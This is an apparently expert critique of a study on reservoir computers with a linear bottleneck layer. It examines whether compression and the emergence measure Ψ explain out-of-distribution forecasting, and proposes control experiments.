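Rajpal and Goodman don't report the input scaling that their search chose, so their reservoir may not be close to linear. *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise* (2026) lists tuned input scalings for reservoirs that process some of the same systems, with 3.0 for Lorenz and 2.6 for Rössler. Scalings that large would push many units well outside the linear range, since tanh(0.1) differs from 0.1 by 0.3 per cent, while tanh(1) is 24 per cent below 1. A strongly nonlinear reservoir can still approximate a straight-line forecast, but the readout has to construct it from curved responses.

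An experiment on a physical reservoir suggests that next-step forecasting often amounts to applying such a rule. In *Reservoir computing in a lithium-based magneto-ionic device*, Das, Mansell and colleagues (2025) used a thin magnetic film whose pattern of magnetic domains changes with an applied voltage. They fed it the Mackey–Glass series and trained a readout on up to 64 measurements of the pattern. Forecasts were accurate in a short-range regime "dominated by linear extrapolation" and in another regime near the delay built into the equation.

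For one step ahead at the slowest input rate, the lowest error came from 20 training frames and heavy smoothing, while for 50 steps ahead it came from 400 frames and no smoothing. Longer training usually helped, but not at short range, probably because less training reduced overfitting, as Das and colleagues suggest. If the same is true of Rajpal and Goodman's task, limiting the readout's freedom would improve next-step forecasts even if the network learned nothing more about the underlying system.

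### The best defence of the bottleneck

A defender of the bottleneck could accept that the two designs express the same functions but argue that the layer changes which one training finds. Training with the layer found a readout that generalised, and training without it did not. A preference among solutions that fit the data is called an inductive bias, and it can have large effects.

*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) shows how a second linear layer can create such a bias. It proves that penalising the squared weights of both layers is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values. A ridge penalty on a single matrix instead penalises the sum of its squared singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 has the same ridge penalty as a matrix with two singular values of 0.71. Their nuclear norms are 1 and 1.41, so the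 two-layer penalty favours the first matrix, which has lower rank, even though the one-layer and two-layer networks can both represent either matrix.

This theorem doesn't directly apply to the reservoir experiment, where V apparently had no penalty. A preference for low rank would also be a disadvantage there, because accurate forecasts under all rotations require a readout of rank ten. So even if the layer has a useful inductive bias, it probably isn't a preference for fewer dimensions.

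Adding a trained linear layer is still an easy way to improve forecasts on new rotations and new systems for anyone who uses this reservoir, these training data and this procedure. But the claim that compression is necessary holds only if other ways of fitting the same reservoir fail, and Rajpal and Goodman tried only one.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Whether the bottleneck causes the gain depends largely on how carefully Rajpal and Goodman fitted the network without it. They searched for good reservoir settings once, used them in all their experiments, and don't describe a separate search for the network without the bottleneck. The search probably included the ridge penalty, because the follow-up lists it among the settings varied around the optimum. If they ran the search on the bottleneck network, they chose a penalty for a readout from ten units, and there is no reason to expect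 the same value to suit a readout from 500.

The best penalty can differ widely between systems. *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise* reports tuned values of 0.00057 for Lorenz and 0.0000016 for Rössler, a ratio of about 370, although the two series have the same length. Rajpal and Goodman train on both systems with one readout and one penalty.

The number of rotations also matters. A rough count shows how a direct readout could fit twelve training sequences without learning a rule that they share. Suppose the activity in each sequence occupies about 40 of the reservoir's 500 dimensions. Twelve sequences then occupy at most about 480, so if they overlap little, the readout can use separate directions to forecast each one. With 100 sequences, the directions would have to overlap, and a readout that fitted all the sequences would have to rely on something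 they have in common.

It's also unclear whether both networks were trained on the same rotations. The July paper describes batches of twelve sequences with random rotations. If the program drew a new batch in every epoch, V would have been trained on 1,200 rotations, whereas a single regression on one batch would have used only twelve. The bottleneck network doesn't seem to need new rotations in each epoch, because in the follow-up the error on unseen rotations fell with only twelve training sequences. But new rotations could still have widened the gap between the two networks in the July paper.

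*Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (May 2026) shows how much such details can matter. In it, Lade, Jasti and colleagues re-examined their own finding that a narrow network trained on next-step prediction also reveals which variables in a time series influence which others. In the original comparison, the network seemed to benefit more than a standard method from data in which the researchers had intervened on the variables. The result was significant in all twelve configurations (p < 0.00001).

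Stricter controls removed most of the advantage. About 60 per cent of it came from the larger size of the data set that included the interventions, not from their content. A classical statistical test also showed the remaining effect, and more strongly in larger systems. The bottleneck network forecast less accurately than Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, in all 48 combinations of settings. Lade and colleagues had repeated the original experiment with 20 random seeds instead of 5 and got the same misleading answer. They conclude that adding seeds makes a noisy measurement more precise but cannot reveal that a structural control is missing.

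Their claim was about causal structure, not generalisation to new conditions, so it doesn't predict how the reservoir experiment would turn out. But the point about seeds applies directly. Rajpal and Goodman's follow-up has 20 replicates with 100 settings in each, though it still doesn't include a network without the layer.

### Tests that would decide

Five experiments would separate the effect of compression from that of the training procedure:

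| Test | Supports the bottleneck if | Counts against it if |
|---|---|---|
| Direct readout with its own tuned penalty and reservoir settings | It still fails on new rotations | It matches the bottleneck network |
| Comparison with persistence, linear extrapolation and the best linear rule | The bottleneck network is clearly more accurate | The errors are similar |
| 12, 100 and 1,000 training rotations | The gap between the networks remains | The gap closes |
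| Noisy layer that transmits a set number of bits | Error in new conditions is lowest at an intermediate number | Error only falls as the number rises |
| Closed-loop prediction of new systems | Only the bottleneck network reproduces them | Both networks succeed, or both fail |

The direct readout should be trained in two ways. One version would use ridge regression, with the penalty chosen on unseen rotations, as the other settings are. The other would use gradient descent for the same 100 epochs, starting from the same matrix CV as the bottleneck network. If only the gradient-trained version generalises, the benefit comes from stopping early rather than from the bottleneck layer.

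The noisy layer tests the information bottleneck in the strict sense, which a noiseless layer of any width doesn't. If ten independent units with Gaussian values share B bits per time step equally, the best possible description of the forecast loses a fraction 2^(−B/5) of its variance. That is 6 per cent at 20 bits, 0.4 per cent at 40 and 0.02 per cent at 60. The layer would need about 38 bits to match persistence at N_τ = 20. The experiment would also have to limit the variance of the units, because training could otherwise enlarge V until the noise no longer mattered, just as it can escape the ridge penalty. The Kullback–Leibler penalty that Alemi and colleagues used on image classifiers prevents this.

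In closed loop, the simple rules fail in obvious ways. Persistence repeats the same value for ever, and linear extrapolation moves away in a straight line. A low next-step error is no protection, as *SJEPA* (2026) shows with a bound on how errors accumulate. If a model's error on each step is at most δ, and the model stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most L per step, then after h steps from a correct starting state the error is at most

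δ (Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1).

With δ = 0.005 and L = 1.01, the bound reaches 0.85 after 100 steps, almost the standard deviation of a unit-variance signal. The closed-loop test therefore needs to measure both the error over increasing horizons and the distance between the true and predicted long-run distributions, as Zhang and Gilpin's experiment did. Rajpal and Goodman's network currently fails in closed loop. A network that had learned only a straight-line rule would fail too, but so might one that had learned a good model of the dynamics from next-step errors alone.

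## Whether measured compression and emergence track generalisation

Rajpal and Goodman also track how compressed and how "emergent" the bottleneck layer's activity is during training. They write in the abstract that emergence "reliably predicts generalisation performance". If so, a researcher could tell from a network's internal activity how well it will perform in new conditions.

### What Ψ measures

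The emergence measure, Ψ, compares a summary of the network with the network's single units. The summary s consists of three numbers, the strongest principal components of the bottleneck layer's activity. If hᵢ is the activity of reservoir unit i, then

Ψ = I(sₜ; sₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(hᵢ,ₜ; sₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all 500 units. The first term is the information that the summary carries about its own next value. The second adds up what each unit, taken alone, carries about that value.

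Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) introduced Ψ in *Reconciling emergences* and illustrated it with parity. Suppose a system consists of three bits that change at random at each step, except that their parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) stays the same 90 per cent of the time. The parity then carries 0.53 bits of information about its own next value and no single bit carries any, so Ψ is 0.53. Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive Ψ is sufficient for what they call causal emergence, where a summary predicts the system's future in a way that no single part does. "Causal" refers only to prediction here, so a high Ψ doesn't show that the summary causes anything.

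Suppose the system has 500 identical bits, which all keep their common value 90 per cent of the time, and let the summary be that value. The summary is exactly as predictable as the parity was, but each of the 500 bits carries the same 0.53 bits of information. The formula subtracts all 500 contributions, so Ψ is about −265.

A reservoir lies between these extremes. Its units all respond to the same ten inputs, so they share much of their information, and Ψ subtracts the shared part many times. If the summary carried 12 bits about its next value and 500 units carried an average of 0.1 bits each about that value, Ψ would be 12 − (500 × 0.1) = −38. In the November follow-up, Ψ is negative throughout training, as Rajpal and Goodman expect for 500 units.

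A negative Ψ is inconclusive, so Rajpal and Goodman interpret its changes and treat a higher value as a higher degree of emergence. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this interpretation in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*. They calculated Ψ for a chain of randomly moving particles, with the centre of mass as the summary. Ψ was positive when the particles had no influence on each other, at about 0.3 bits from the second step to the third in a very long chain, and connecting the particles with weak springs lowered it. Liardi and colleagues conclude that the sign of Ψ can be meaningful but its size doesn't indicate a level of emergence. Ψ is always negative in the reservoir, so Rajpal and Goodman's interpretation depends on its size.

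### Correcting for shared information

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) propose adding back the over-subtracted information in stages. The first stage restores the information that all n units share, the second restores what groups of n − 1 units share, and so on down to pairs. Their examples assume that a group shares as much information as its least informative member carries.

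The correction made a large difference in groups of ten. Its first stage raised Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66 for simulated birds circling tightly together, and from −0.01 to 0.98 for real fish swimming in schools.

Rajpal and Goodman applied the second-stage correction in their follow-up, and describe it as restoring what pairs of units share. In the formula of Sas and colleagues, the second stage covers pairs only if the system has three units. With 500 units it covers groups of 499. Under the least-informative-member rule, the whole second-stage correction then comes to

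m₁ + 498 m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the amounts carried by the two least informative units. If the units in the example above carried amounts spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 bits, the correction would add only 0.2 bits to −38. It works for birds and fish because all ten animals carry similar amounts.

Applying every stage of the correction would make Ψ positive but less interesting, because three numbers that together follow a three-dimensional system will nearly always carry more information about the summary's next value than one unit does. Under the same rule, the fully corrected Ψ is the summary's information about its own next value minus that of the single most informative unit, which in the example is 12 − 0.2 = 11.8 bits.

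Another difficulty is that the Gaussian estimate counts only linear dependence. Ψ comes out too high if the estimate misses nonlinear dependence between a unit's activity and the summary, and too low if it misses nonlinear dependence between the summary's current and next values. So Ψ can change during training because these relations become more or less linear, even if the true information stays the same.

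The first term of Ψ also depends on how closely the samples are spaced. With the smooth autocorrelation curve assumed in the previous section, one component carries 3.8 bits about its next value at N_τ = 20 and 1.9 bits at N_τ = 5. A summary that copied the input would show the same difference. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge in the follow-up that the trend in Ψ depends on sampling.

### Ψ and prediction error in the July experiment

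During training, the prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ first fell and then rose to its highest value. Rajpal and Goodman call the fall in Ψ a memorisation phase and the rise a generalisation phase, and connect the turning point to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but its error on new data stays high for a long time before dropping. In the follow-up, however, the reservoir's error on unseen rotations and held-out systems fell steadily from the start.

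To relate Ψ to performance, Rajpal and Goodman separated its two terms and divided each by the corresponding value for the system's true state. They then fitted a regression across all their trained models,

error = b₀ + b₁ × (summary term) + b₂ × (unit term) + an offset for each system.

A higher summary term was associated with lower error. A higher unit term was also associated with lower error when considered alone, but with higher error once the regression included the summary term. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that networks that generalise have highly predictable summaries, distributed so widely that no single unit carries much information about them.

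Such a reversal is common when two predictors rise and fall together. Suppose the error is exactly 10 − 2M + m, where M is the summary term and m is the unit term, and m tends to rise by one whenever M does. Across all networks, the error tends to fall by one for each unit increase in m. Among networks with the same M, it rises by one. The second result therefore depends on the small differences in m among those networks.

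The regression is also a weak test of generalisation. It pools training systems with held-out ones, so it mostly tests whether Ψ's two terms are associated with accurate prediction of any kind. It also relates the error on a system to measurements made on that same system, but forecasting how a network will do in new conditions would require measurements from the training data alone.

Across task difficulty levels, more emergence went with worse predictions. Networks trained on harder tasks ended with a higher normalised Ψ and had higher errors.

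Much of the link between Ψ and accuracy also follows from the architecture:

1. As the previous section showed, an accurate ten-unit layer holds the forecast of the next input in different coordinates.
2. Within one noise-free sequence, that forecast is a rotated copy of the system's next state, xₜ₊₁. Three components of the layer's activity will then almost always be an invertible linear transformation of xₜ₊₁.
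3. Such transformations don't change Gaussian mutual information. The first term of Ψ therefore equals I(xₜ₊₁; xₜ₊₂), and each term in the sum equals I(hᵢ,ₜ; xₜ₊₂).
4. Neither quantity depends on the bottleneck weights. Every accurate forecaster that uses the same reservoir has the same Ψ.

This includes a direct readout with no bottleneck layer, if one takes the three strongest components of its ten outputs as the summary. As the error approaches zero, Ψ has to approach this fixed value however the network reached it, so Ψ and the error are almost bound to be related late in training.

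### The information bottleneck loss

Rajpal and Goodman also monitored the information bottleneck loss,

I(hₜ; sₜ) − β I(sₜ; yₜ₊₁),

with β = 1, where hₜ is the activity of the whole reservoir and yₜ₊₁ the next input. It rose early in training and then fell, and its turning point came after that of Ψ. Across trained models, a higher final Ψ went with a lower loss, which they interpret as evidence that generalisation goes with representations that are both compressed and emergent.

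The first term should be infinite because the summary is an exact linear function of the reservoir's activity. This makes the determinant of the joint covariance matrix of h and s zero, and the Gaussian formula divides by that determinant. Rajpal and Goodman don't explain how they kept the result finite. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which amounts to assuming a little noise.

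The answer then depends on that constant. The three components carry about 30 bits if the assumed noise has a millionth of the variance of each summary component, and about 45 if it has a billionth. For a fixed noise level, doubling every bottleneck weight adds 3 bits but leaves the forecasts unchanged. The rise and fall of the loss could therefore partly reflect changes in the size of the weights. Saxe, Goldfeld and their colleagues found a similar problem in feedforward networks, where apparent compression depended on the bins.

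The second term is finite, but it largely duplicates the prediction error. Under the Gaussian formula, I(sₜ; yₜ₊₁) depends only on how much of the next input's variation a linear regression on the summary leaves unexplained. The second term also overlaps with the first term of Ψ, since the next input and the next summary both follow the state of the same system. A negative correlation between Ψ and the loss is therefore expected, because they measure nearly the same thing.

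### The November follow-up

The follow-up, *Invariance before structure*, adds a second measure, Λ, which asks whether reservoirs with different settings end up with equally informative summaries. Rajpal and Goodman varied five settings, including the leak rate, the input scaling and the ridge penalty, by up to 30 per cent around their best values. Then they calculated

Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in the summary) / (information about the settings in the reservoir's activity).

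The summary was a single feature, its mutual information with the system's true state. Λ is 1 if that feature carries no information about the settings, and 0 if it carries as much as statistics of the reservoir's activity do.

Λ rose from the start of training, going from about 0.78 to 0.96 on the training sequences, with half of this rise complete by about epoch 8. Ψ reached its lowest point by about epoch 10 and had completed half of its later rise by about epoch 40. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the layer first becomes independent of the particular reservoir and only then learns the structure of the task.

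The two controls are the most informative part. One shuffled the targets in time within each sequence, and the other took them from a different sequence. Either way, the network could no longer learn how one step leads to the next.

| Measure | Correct targets | Scrambled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ψ in the first epochs | Falls | Falls |
| Ψ later in training | Rises until the end | Doesn't recover |
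| Λ on training sequences | Rises to about 0.96 | Rises to about 0.85, then levels off |

The early dip in Ψ can't be a sign of memorising the task, since it appears even when there is no sequence to learn. The later rise does depend on learning the task, but it happens as the forecasts become accurate, which forces Ψ towards its fixed value.

Networks with correct targets gained about 115 nats more in Ψ than the controls. If this came from the summary's self-prediction, each of the summary's three components would have to gain about 38 nats. That means cutting the unexplained share of its variance by a factor of about 10³³, which is beyond the precision of computer calculations. Most of the gain must therefore come from the sum over units, where an average fall of 0.23 nats per unit is enough. The reservoir's activity doesn't change during training, so the layer must have moved to a summary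 that single units reveal less about.

These results don't test whether emergence helps in new conditions. Ψ and Λ followed similar courses on training sequences, unseen rotations and held-out systems. Rajpal and Goodman don't report whether the networks with higher Ψ or Λ had lower errors on held-out systems. Λ can be high without accuracy, because networks that all represent the true state equally badly would also score close to 1. With noisy input, the controls reached a Λ of about 0.95 without learning the task.

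### Recordings from rats and monkeys

In the July paper, Rajpal and Goodman looked for the same dip and rise in recordings from eight rats. Over eight sessions, the rats learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze while electrodes recorded from the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex. For each session, the researchers trained a small network with a linear bottleneck to predict the rat's next position and velocity from the firing rates of one region. They then calculated Ψ from the bottleneck's activity.

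In both regions, Ψ fell in the early sessions and rose in the later ones. Ψ reached its minimum before the decoder's error did, and the error also rose in the final sessions. In the reservoir, Ψ followed a similar curve, but the error kept falling as Ψ rose.

The rat curves also have only eight points per animal. The sum in Ψ has one term for each recorded neuron, so Ψ can shift if the number of usable neurons changes between sessions, and Rajpal and Goodman don't describe a correction for this. The rats stayed in the same maze with the same rule, so the experiment didn't test out-of-distribution generalisation. Rajpal and Goodman say that linking emergence to generalisation in brains will need carefully designed experiments.

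A study of monkeys comes closer to compression in the information bottleneck's sense. Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making*, trained monkeys to judge whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and to reach for the target of that colour. The targets swapped sides at random, so colour alone didn't determine the reach direction. The table shows how often a decoder could identify each variable from activity in two brain areas; chance is 50 per cent.

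| Variable | Prefrontal cortex | Premotor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of reach | 86% | 88% |
| Arrangement of targets | 59% | 52% |
| Colour chosen | 57% | 51% |

The premotor cortex, which is closer to the motor output, kept the direction and lost almost everything else. A recurrent network with three connected areas did the same after ordinary training with no penalty on information. A decoder identified the colour 93 per cent of the time from the network's first area, but only 51 per cent of the time from its third. Kleinman and colleagues found that sparse connections between areas were the main cause of this loss. Recurrent connections in the first area amplified the colour information, but little of it passed to the second.

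eLife published the study by Kleinman and colleagues with an assessment that the evidence for an information bottleneck is "not complete". One reviewer objects that they use the principle only as motivation and never apply it formally, and adds that colour and target arrangement can't be irrelevant, because the decision depends on them. Another notes that in a chain of areas, the first will contain the stimulus and later ones will gradually lose it, whichever brain areas one compares them with. A reviewer of the first version, *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, had also pointed out that the direction could already be read from the prefrontal cortex, so the task didn't require a second area.

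Kleinman and colleagues reply that losing the extra information wasn't inevitable, since later areas could have kept it all for other tasks. This matters for generalisation because the premotor cortex's compressed representation would be of no use if the task changed so that the monkey had to report the colour. But they didn't test a changed task, in monkeys or in networks.

### Changing compression instead of measuring it

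In all of Rajpal and Goodman's comparisons, Ψ and the IB loss are outcomes of training. Anything that makes a network more accurate, such as a better reservoir or an easier task, can change these measures as well as the error. Testing whether compression or emergence causes better generalisation requires changing it directly while keeping the rest of the network as similar as possible.

*Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (Tolle, Luppi and colleagues, 2024) came close to this for Ψ. The study used 100-unit reservoirs without a bottleneck, with connections based on maps of the human brain, and treated the forecast as the summary. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the reservoirs' settings over 3,000 generations. Ψ rose when the algorithm selected for accurate closed-loop forecasts of the Lorenz system, and forecast error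 fell, apart from occasional brief spikes, when it selected for high Ψ.

The result shows that selecting for Ψ can improve a reservoir, and that a reservoir doesn't need a narrow layer to have a high Ψ. But selection changed the whole reservoir, so the lower error could have come from any property correlated with Ψ. In a separate test of 4,000 random reservoirs, forecasts with a positive Ψ usually succeeded in all six systems. Successful forecasts usually had a positive Ψ in only four of the systems, and often had a negative Ψ in the other two, including the Lorenz system.

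The closest experiment on compression is from 2019, when Dong and colleagues trained RNNs with 32 units to predict a randomly disturbed oscillator, a system simple enough that they could calculate the best possible trade-off between remembering the past and predicting the future. With ordinary training, the networks fell short of this optimum and stored details of the past that were useless for prediction. LSTMs were less efficient than plain RNNs. Adding noise to the hidden state during training brought the networks close to the optimum.

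The noise also helped recurrent networks trained on sequences of pen strokes from drawings. With limited training data, it improved their predictions on held-out drawings and the quality of the drawings they generated. Adding the noise was an intervention on compression, but the test data came from the same kind of source as the training data, so the benefit was ordinary rather than out-of-distribution generalisation.

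Dong and colleagues also showed that compression is hard to measure without the Gaussian assumption. One standard lower bound on mutual information that they used can never exceed the logarithm of the number of samples. For the roughly 108,000 states in one of Rajpal and Goodman's training batches, the bound is at most about 17 bits, however much information the layer carries.

The missing experiment would change Ψ in the reservoir itself. Rajpal and Goodman note that their Gaussian estimate is differentiable, so they could add Ψ to the training objective. Training would reward high Ψ in one group of networks, penalise it in another, and ignore it in a third, all with the same reservoir and training sequences. If emergence helps, the first group should have the lowest error on held-out systems among networks with equal training error. The task would need noisy input or long gaps between samples,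 because networks that forecast almost perfectly all have nearly the same Ψ.

A simpler check, which needs no new training method, is to compute Ψ for the network without the bottleneck layer. Rajpal and Goodman report Ψ only for networks with the layer, although the network without it is the one that failed to generalise. If Ψ tracks generalisation, it should be clearly lower for that network's forecasts. A direct readout with a better ridge penalty should then raise Ψ only if it also reduces the errors on new rotations and systems.
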